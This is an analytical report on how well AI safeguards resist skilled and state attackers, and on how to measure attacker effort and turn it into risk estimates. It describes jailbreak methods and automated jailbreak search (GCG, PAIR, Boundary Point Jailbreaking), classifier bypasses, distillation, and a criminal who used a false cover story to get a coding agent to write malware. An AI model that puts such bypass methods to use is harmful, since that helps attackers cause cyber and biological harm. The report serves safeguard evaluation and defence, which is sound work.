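Anthropic's biology cases illustrate how a safeguard can limit the help skilled people get even if it cannot shut them out. One researcher, working in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services, spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. After reading the conversations, Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, but it did not compare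 the researcher's progress with and without Claude. It does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, met similar resistance when it tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered their safeguards weaker. Zhipu is a company collecting training data, not an intelligence service, but it had money, skilled staff and hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The case is evidence that a strong safeguard can turn away a well-resourced organisation. It also shows that the safeguard's benefit depends on the next-best model available, because the attacker loses only the difference between that model and the protected one.

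Bans have had less lasting effects. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, some with links to military institutions, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. The platform also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

### Misuse and theft are separate tasks

A state can misuse a model through an account or by stealing its weights (the model's parameters). An account gives it answers one at a time, under the developer's filters and monitoring, whereas stolen weights let it run the model without either. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues note in a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, a standard reference on weight theft, that a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run it.

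Model theft and jailbreaking require different defences. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites to protect models from the most advanced states. These sites would use strictly separated systems and one-way data links, and operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Such measures would not stop a customer from jailbreaking the model, and refusal training would not stop a spy from copying it. A developer that says its systems can withstand a state therefore needs to specify whether it means theft, jailbreaking or both.

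The tasks are still connected because a state can choose the easier route, so a nearly perfect filter achieves little if the state can steal the weights, as does a secure data centre if an ordinary account gives the state everything it wants. Some attackers combine the routes through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They use ordinary access, as in misuse, but end up with a model they can run themselves, as in theft. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, and warns that its safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

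### RAND's five levels

Developers who include states in an adversary model must also decide how strong a state attacker to assume. RAND defines five levels of operational capacity by the attacker's resources, and the names of the levels are only examples. It developed the levels with the help of interviews with 32 experts in security and AI.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
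|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic effort | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people from several professions, including espionage | One year | Up to $10 million |
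| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. RAND used the scale to judge 38 ways of stealing weights. Eight were probably infeasible at the first three levels but feasible at OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the others, so the ratings are least certain for state attackers.

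RAND expressly excluded the misuse of legitimate access, but its figures for people, time and money are still useful for assessing it. Anthropic's first bounty programme took about 4,720 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about what ten people do in three months, near the lower end of OC3 by effort alone. An OC4 operation would involve 100 person-years, roughly 40 times as much. Few developers could pay for a test of that size, so a claim that a safeguard withstands a state's standard operations would have to be extrapolated from much smaller tests.

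RAND's ranking of attackers carries over less well from theft to misuse. A larger team with better infrastructure can do everything a smaller one can when stealing a model, but one gifted hobbyist may find a jailbreak that a hundred trained hackers miss. The scale does not measure jailbreaking skill separately or include the biologists or chemists who would judge a model's answers. It also describes operations that can end after one success, whereas someone misusing a model may need access for months and could lose it at any time.

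RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has already adapted the scale to protecting the ideas behind AI training, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. That use still concerns keeping secrets. To adapt the scale to misuse of AI, a developer could keep the resource figures and add jailbreaking skill, subject expertise and the number of accounts.

### Restricting who gets access

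A developer can also accept that its filters will not stop a state and instead limit the most dangerous functions to fewer customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra: the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber functions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

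Anthropic does not offer Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public. Its most capable public model, Fable, has stricter cyber safeguards than its other public models. In the eight months its 2026 report covers, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or the Mythos models and no attempts to distil the Mythos models. This is encouraging, though Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Restricted access addresses a weakness that better filters cannot remove, because filters assess requests and the same request may come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to work on toxins and venoms. The biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets help that would let novices make known weapons, and this research could also have produced medicines. Anthropic concluded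 that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

Having fewer customers also makes monitoring easier. A monitor that flags 5% of innocent users would raise about 50,000 false alarms among a million users but about 25 among 500 approved organisations, few enough for staff to investigate each one. The advantage shrinks if the approved organisations are security companies, because their legitimate work looks much like an attack and the monitor may flag far more than 5% of them.

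### What a front company can do

A state could get around the restrictions by registering a front company and having it approved as a customer. The company could hire qualified staff and do some genuine security work, so it could truthfully answer most of a developer's questions. Misleading people who can ask for documents and references is harder than misleading a model, as GTG-1002 did, but intelligence services have experience with this kind of deception.

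Anthropic reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious links to it. Anthropic believes the aim was to collect training data, so the case is not evidence of state espionage. But a state that wanted to misuse a restricted model could hide its involvement in the same way.

A state could also place someone inside an approved organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described accounts used to prepare apparently fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs, in a pattern consistent with North Korean schemes. An approved company that hired such a person might give them access to the restricted model, and the developer would find nothing wrong when it checked the company.

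Attackers can also use stolen credentials to gain access. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed, but a state could keep trying for much longer.

Restricted access can still make misuse slower and riskier for a state. Building a convincing front company may take months, compared with minutes to open a consumer account, and a single ban could waste all that work. The company also gives investigators registrations, payments and employees to trace. A developer may need its government's help to recognise a front, since intelligence agencies hold information about foreign companies that AI developers lack. Restricted access also burdens some legitimate users, because a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need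 a strong defensive tool as much as an approved security company does, but have less chance of getting it.

### Measuring what a capable team gains

The best evidence on whether safeguards should aim to stop states would come from a trial with experienced professional hackers. Researchers could assign similar teams to the same simulated networks, giving some the best open-weight model, some a closed model with its safeguards on, and the rest the same closed model with its safeguards off. The difference in results between the teams with the open model and those with the unsafeguarded closed model would show how much a state that already has an open model gains by bypassing the safeguards.

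If the teams broke into 12 of 20 networks with the open model and 13 with the unguarded closed one, a developer would have little reason to spend heavily on stopping states. If they broke into 12 and 19, the case for stronger safeguards or restricted access would be much better. Results from the group with safeguards on would show how much of that gain the existing safeguards already prevent. A similar trial in biology could ask trained virologists to plan harmless experiments that need the same skills as dangerous ones. Both trials should record time as well as success, because a state that would have succeeded anyway may still benefit greatly from finishing a year earlier.

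A trial could not show how a real state would respond to being blocked. Showing that would require developers to publish when each known misuse began, when they detected it, and how soon the same people returned or moved to another model. Governments and security companies could add cases reported by victims, including attacks using open-weight models, where developers cannot see the misuse. If most blocked groups resumed the same work within days, as the operator of the virology platform did, bans would be little more than a nuisance. If they lost months or settled for much weaker models, safeguards would be worth having even though a state could eventually get past them. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 gives the date of detection but not the date the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bans cut it short or came after the group had most of what it wanted.

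## Whether one person needs both jailbreaking skill and subject expertise

A government can hire both an expert jailbreaker and a virologist, but an attacker working alone needs both skills. Many arguments that a model is safe rely on the assumption that people who can get past safeguards seldom have the training or the wish to cause mass harm, and that people with the training and the wish seldom know how to jailbreak. Critics reply that one person does not need both skills, because someone else can supply the jailbreak or a program can write it, and the jailbroken model may supply some of the missing expertise in biology or hacking.

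### How much depends on the assumption

Suppose 1% of would-be attackers can jailbreak a model and 5% have the subject expertise to use its answers. If the two skills are independent, 0.05% have both, or five people in 10,000. If everyone with the expertise can get a jailbreak from someone else, the number of capable attackers rises a hundredfold, to 500 in 10,000.

| Assumption | Capable attackers per 10,000 |
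|---|---|
| Each attacker needs both skills | 5 |
| One in ten of the experts who cannot jailbreak gets a jailbreak from someone else | About 55 |
| Every expert can get a jailbreak | 500 |
| The model supplies the expertise, but each attacker must jailbreak it unaided | 100 |
| The model supplies the expertise and everyone can get a jailbreak | 10,000 |

These percentages are invented, and treating the two skills as independent is a simplification. The size of the increase depends on the share of experts who can jailbreak, not the share of all attackers who can. If 4% of the experts can, 20 people have both skills, and sharing makes the group 25 times as large instead of 100. The smaller the share of experts who can jailbreak, the more sharing weakens a safety argument that relies on few people having both skills.

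The calculation starts from people who already want to attack, so the fact that most jailbreakers mean no harm does little to lower the result. Some of the experts will never get a shared jailbreak, or will get it too late. But even if only one in ten gets it in time, the group of attackers is still eleven times larger than if each attacker needed both skills.

### The jailbreak tax

All of these figures assume that a jailbroken model still gives good answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested that assumption. It is hard to grade instructions for a bomb, so they used harmless maths and biology questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They then applied eight jailbreaks and counted how many of the resulting answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

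(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The calculation of lost accuracy leaves out questions that the model still refuses. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Larger versions of Llama did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

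A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that better models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. The researchers tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. They used multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, and kept the best score from ten ways of asking. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions.

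Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to stronger models handling complicated jailbreaks that confuse weaker ones. Their result is the better guide to recent models, though they tested only one company's models, on harmless questions. It also removes a reason for developers to worry less about jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues advise that a safety case should not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse.

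Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the 7.7% average may not reflect the loss for an attacker, who has to use one that does. The best of those that get past reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the three models that the classifiers protect. Another reduced it by 10 to 14%, and some of the more elaborate ones by about a third. The loss has therefore nearly disappeared for people with the best jailbreak, but it may still be large for others.

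The performance lost to jailbreaking also depends on the type of task. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on questions that mostly test recall and 21.8% on those that need the most reasoning. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, which required several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. If that result holds up, jailbreaks reduce a model's performance even more on agentic tasks than on questions.

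The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, hurts a novice more than an expert. Suppose a plan needs ten correct answers from a model that is normally right 90% of the time, and the attacker cannot recognise a wrong one. Without the tax, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. A tax of 33.1% reduces it to 0.6%, a tax of 7.7% to 16%, and a tax of 2% to 28%. An expert who spots the wrong answers and asks again loses only time. A smaller tax therefore weakens one reason an attacker needs subject expertise.

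### Programs that write jailbreaks

An attacker with no jailbreaking skill might also get help from software. Nikolić and colleagues tested two methods in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the questions when asked directly, but both methods got it to answer more than 99% of them. At least one method used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, to write the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks in this test reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

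The target was easier to jailbreak than a current product, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small, older model and the questions were maths problems reworded to mention crimes or weapons. A model that answers these problems might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The result does show that a person can delegate the persuasion to a program, much as Nasr and colleagues used a language model to search for attacks on a dozen defences.

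Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and others published in 2026, has been tested on better-defended models. It finds jailbreaks with a search procedure and does not need a language model to invent them. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against the classifiers on Anthropic's own products, 92 to 100% of jailbroken requests got through, depending on the model. The attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at the highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues measured the success rate on just 25 harmful biology requests, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the classifiers clearly failed against the attack.

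This attack requires someone to build the program, pay for the search and keep enough accounts open to finish it, and Zhu and colleagues describe the attacker as well-resourced. But one run produced 135 versions of the jailbreak, which the attacker could sell or share. A tester who assumes that biologists can't jailbreak therefore also has to consider whether they could get a jailbreak from someone else.

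### Whether a model can replace a biologist's knowledge

For someone who can jailbreak but knows no biology, the AI models of mid-2025 already made up for much of the missing knowledge in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard questions and programming tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and compared work done with AI models to work done with the internet alone.

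The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison may overstate how well the novices did. In one virology task, both groups of novices received the key scientific paper, and those with models did no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because participants who had the paper needed to read it rather than search for sources.

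Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That is weaker evidence than a count of refusals, and the test questions were less openly harmful than a request for a weapon. Some participants, though novices in biology, also had experience in prompt engineering or red-teaming, so they may have had some skill at jailbreaking.

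### The laboratory trial

Laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice, which a text conversation may not provide. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with laboratory work in a randomised trial. The research group Active Site gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

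Half of the novices in the trial could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. This gave the second group most of what a jailbreak would have given them, and the trial tested how much it helped them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and this difference was well within chance. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

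After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and a large benefit. People who had AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

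The trial had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect on the main measure. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but they may still have had a smaller effect.

The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn sterile technique better by watching it. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for help.

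The trial is evidence against the bottom row of the table above, where a model supplies all the expertise and every would-be attacker becomes capable. It has much less bearing on the 500 experts who already have laboratory skills and lack only a jailbreak. The organisers also blocked email and messaging, so participants could not get help from other people, whereas a real novice could ask a friend with laboratory experience to look at a failed culture. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials.

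### Why the result may already be out of date

Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 became available in August 2025. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which performs about as well overall as a model released after the trial ended. If it is comparably good at biology, a novice can now run a better model at home than most participants used. Users may also have become better at using models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

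One of the trial's authors makes a similar point in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. He calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and notes that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. He wants new trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but he considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without to complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That increase is smaller than the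 uplift, which suggests they expected other obstacles to remain.

Experts may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. An attacker might then need general scientific training instead of the exact specialism, and the 5% in the example would grow. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that carry out some biological design work for less skilled users and let experts test many more designs.

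The novice trial cannot measure either effect. METR's post calls for researchers to start piloting expert trials now. According to the post, these are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer supervision.

### Hacking skill as a sign of danger

Early evidence that models were making hackers more dangerous was thin. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that a model's scores are a poor measure of danger without evidence on which attackers would use it and what they would gain. They pointed out that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. This was probably because writing the emails had never been the hard part.

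Later cases make that less reassuring. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 extortion campaign that Anthropic investigated. A criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in about a month. The criminal got past the safeguards with a false cover story, and the agent broke into networks, wrote malware and drafted ransom notes. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the link between an attacker's sophistication and the complexity of the attack no longer holds.

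Anthropic has since looked for that link in its own records. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm.

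Technical sophistication had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it explains about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used predicted the score about as weakly. Accounts that used Claude to move through a network after breaking in had some of the highest scores. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

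The correlation is weak partly because of how Anthropic built the score. An expert who needs little help from Claude gets a lower score for the model's contribution, even if the attack is more dangerous. The data also exclude harmless users and any attackers skilled enough to avoid detection, and correlations within a group selected this way can be misleading. The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded. The study therefore supports the claim that unskilled people can get dangerous help, but it doesn't show that they are as dangerous as skilled people.

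The highest-scoring attacker, the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the system it built around Claude, which let the model link the stages of an attack with little human help. Building that system took skill, but not the same skill as breaking into a network by hand. Guru and colleagues expect that less skilled people will eventually be able to build and run such systems. Once someone shares a finished system, as people already share jailbreaks, the next user may not need to build anything.

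Anthropic's scores do not rate jailbreaking skill separately from hacking skill, so they cannot show how often one person has both. To avoid this problem, testers could vary the skills independently by giving a working jailbreak to one group that knows no hacking and another that does, then comparing what each group gets the model to do. If the groups did about equally well, a safety argument could no longer rely on attackers lacking hacking expertise.

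## How attacker effort is measured and turned into a risk estimate

Testers who compare groups of attackers need to know how hard each group worked as well as how often it succeeded. Most published tests report only an attack success rate at one fixed query budget, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers within ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two models are asked for a defamatory article. Both have a 100% attack success rate within ten attempts, even though one complies at once and the other only on the tenth attempt.

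Testing with a fixed number of attempts can also rank two attacks in the wrong order. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) compares two published methods, Augmentation and ADV-LLM, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt per request, but Augmentation had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have wrongly judged ADV-LLM the more dangerous method, at least when attackers can automate repeated attempts.

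The simplest remedy is to report success at several attempt budgets. The success rate after N attempts, written ASR@N, is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Plotting ASR@N against N also shows how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate τ, written Budget@τ.

### Repeated attempts on easy and hard requests

Suppose that every attempt on every request has the same independent chance p of success. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attempts fail with probability

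(1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the attacker gets 63.4% of requests answered within 100 attempts and 90% within 230.

Real requests differ, because a model may answer one readily and almost never answer another. Feng and colleagues therefore give each request its own p and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The share of requests near a given p is proportional to

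p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

To find the average failure rate, multiply this by (1 − p)^N and add up over all values of p. The multiplication only changes the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, which gives another Beta curve. The average failure rate is therefore the ratio of two known constants, B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β), where B is the total area under each curve. When N is large, this ratio is close to

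C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β but not on N. With one shared p, each extra attempt multiplies the failure rate by the same fraction, so it soon becomes negligible. With varying p, failure falls only as a power of N, because the requests still unanswered are increasingly the hard ones. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero.

The next table compares three safeguards that each fail on an average of 1% of requests when the attacker makes a single attempt. It gives the share of requests that the attacker gets answered at least once.

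| Attempts per request | Same 1% chance on every request | α = 0.5, β = 49.5 | α = 0.1, β = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 78.3% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | Virtually 100% | 93.0% | 50.2% |

Getting 90% of requests answered takes 230 attempts per request in the first case, about 4,900 in the second and about 94 billion in the third. The third safeguard may still be poor, because an attacker gets more than a fifth of the requests answered within 100 attempts, and someone who can choose between several ways to cause harm will pick the one whose questions the model answers most easily.

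Forecasts diverge in the same way. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each request and succeeds on 40% of them. If every request has the same chance, failure after 10,000 attempts is 0.6 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero, so the forecast is 100%. Under the Beta assumption, the forecast is approximately

1 − (1 − 0.40) × (100 ÷ 10,000)^α

This gives 85% if α is 0.3 and 62% if α is 0.1. On a set of 200 requests, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by 76 requests.

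### Forecasting from a small test

Feng and colleagues estimate α from the test data. They make a modest number of attempts on each request, count the successes, fit a Beta curve to those counts, and extrapolate. With 100 attempts per request, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts have an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline method was off by 12.04 points, far more than either figure. These errors don't cover forecasts for 10,000 attempts, which extrapolate ten times further.

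Feng and colleagues checked their fitting method in a simulation with 159 requests. Even a real test that small would need 15,900 attempts at 100 per request, more than any person would make by hand. Fewer may be enough, because in the simulation, estimates of α and β from 50 attempts per request were almost as good as those from 1,000. That result assumes that the chances of success across requests follow a Beta distribution.

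Errors by the judge, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly records a success once in every 1,000 attempts on average. After 1,000 attempts per request, the test will show success on about 63% of requests. Actual error rates can be much higher than in this example. The judge in the MLCommons test flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a check against human labels. A person should read at least a sample of the recorded successes before anyone relies on a forecast for a large number of attempts.

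The method also treats attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time, so attackers who learn will do better than it predicts. The model's behavior may change too. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly runs its set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A forecast based on October's attempts might not have been accurate for that model in November.

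Data from Gray Swan's Arena can be used to test the assumption that every attacker has the same chance of success on each attempt. Gray Swan reports on its tracker of AI hazards that 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, an average of about 1,260 each, and that 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made that many attempts with a 2.8% chance on each, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. Some people must have made far fewer attempts than others or had a much lower chance on each one. The success rate per attempt therefore doesn't describe the typical participant or the best one.

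### Computing cost

Counting attempts gives a quick message the same weight as an hour of computer search. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead add up the arithmetic operations an attack requires, including those of the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge. They compare this total to the "work factor" in cryptography, the computation needed to break a system. Their main summary figure is the average computation an attacker has used per request by the time half of all requests have succeeded.

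One study tested ten open-weight models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and allowed up to ten attempts per harmful request. The requests came from two public sets, one of 200 and one of 100. Of the three attacks used, JailBroken picks from ready-made templates, PAIR has a language model revise each prompt, and GCG searches for a prompt using the target model's parameters.

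Two models ranked differently when compared by the compute an attack needed instead of by its success rate. The GCG attack succeeded on 73% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, so Qwen3-4B-SafeRL looks slightly safer. But reaching a 50% success rate took about 400 trillion operations on Qwen2.5-7B and 189 trillion on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which makes Qwen2.5-7B look about twice as hard to break.

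Most of that difference probably comes from the models' size. Each step of the attack requires running the target, and a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.75 times as much computation per step as one with 4 billion. The same problem affects the finding that larger models resist GCG better. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version, but the larger model is 14 times the size. For the template attacks, the computation increased by a factor of only 2.8.

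Other results do not depend on size. The four versions of Tulu 3 all have 8 billion parameters and come from successive stages of training. The version from the first stage of instruction training resisted best. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time against it and 90% of the time against the final version, which a developer would normally release. In the Qwen3 family, extra safety training increased the effort needed for PAIR by 43% and for the template attack by 16%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who had tested only PAIR would have missed the greater vulnerability to GCG. Within a single model, the effort an attack required varied up to fivefold between categories of harm, so an average can hide how much effort is needed in the category a particular attacker cares about.

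In absolute terms, all these attacks were cheap. A full GCG run on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor. That is at most three minutes per request, or five cents at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour. Computing cost is useful for ranking attacks and models, but a cost this low would deter nobody. GCG also requires the target's parameters, which customers of a commercial service do not have. When Ehghaghi and colleagues built attacks on one open model and used them on another, only 15% succeeded. For someone attacking a commercial model, skill, time and accounts are probably much scarcer than computing power.

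### Time to first success

The hours red-teamers spend capture some of the attacker effort that computing cost leaves out. But many red-teamers stop without finding anything, so a tester cannot average only the times of those who succeed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can handle these cases. It keeps each unsuccessful attempt and treats the hours spent as a lower bound on the hours needed.

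Imagine ten red-teamers. One finds a jailbreak after 10 hours and another after 30. Four give up after 20 hours and four after 40, all without success. The simple success rate is two in ten, but only five people were still trying at the 30-hour mark, and one of them succeeded. The estimated share who would still have nothing after 30 hours is

9/10 × 4/5 = 72%

The estimated success rate by that point is therefore 28%, assuming the four who left early were as likely to succeed as those who stayed. If they left because they were making no progress, 28% is too high.

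Survival analysis also shows whether attackers' chance of success per hour changes over time. A constant chance corresponds to the formula with one shared p. If the chance falls, the strongest attackers may have succeeded early, or only hard requests may remain. If it rises, people are probably learning. In Anthropic's week-long public demonstration, all four successes came in the last two days, so a test that ended on day five would have recorded none. This timing fits learning better than luck.

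Costs in money can also be lower bounds. When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported a cost above $14,000. Hours and dollars don't measure the attacker's skill, which is why the Common Criteria's attack potential scores rate expertise separately from time.

### From delay to expected harm

A developer who knows that a safeguard takes an attacker 40 hours to get past must still decide whether 40 hours is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the main difficulty, since nobody can set a pass mark without knowing what level of risk it corresponds to. A hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues from AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT proposes a way to connect attacker effort to risk.

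1. **Measure the effort.** Each red-teamer works through a set of harmful requests. A grader gives every answer a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The result is a curve for each person that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.
2. **Combine the curves.** The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost, then merges and extends the curves into an estimate of E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.
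3. **Estimate the risk without safeguards.** Experts judge how many serious attempts novices make each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. They make one estimate for a world without the assistant and one for a world with an unguarded assistant.
4. **Add the delay.** If an attacker with the unguarded assistant would reach a certain chance of success after t days and r requests, the attacker now reaches it after t + E(r) days. Some will have given up by then.
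5. **Compare with the threshold.** Expected annual harm is the number of attempts, times the average chance of success, times the damage per success. The developer subtracts the harm expected without the assistant. What remains is the uplift, which must stay below a threshold set in advance.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Novices make 50 serious attempts a year, and each takes at least 14 days of work. Under Klempner's proposed rule, half of those still trying give up each time the required effort doubles. An attack takes 700 days of work without AI and 70 with the unguarded assistant. One in ten of those who put in the required time succeeds, and each success causes $100 million in damage.

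Without AI, an attack takes 700 days and one person a year persists that long, so the expected harm is $10 million. With the unguarded assistant, an attack takes 70 days and ten people a year persist that long, so the expected harm is $100 million. An attacker makes three requests a day, or 210 over those 70 days. If getting past the safeguards takes an extra day per request, an attack takes 280 days. Between two and three people a year persist that long, and the expected harm is $25 million. The safeguarded assistant then adds $15 million to the expected harm without AI, which would be below a threshold of $20 million.

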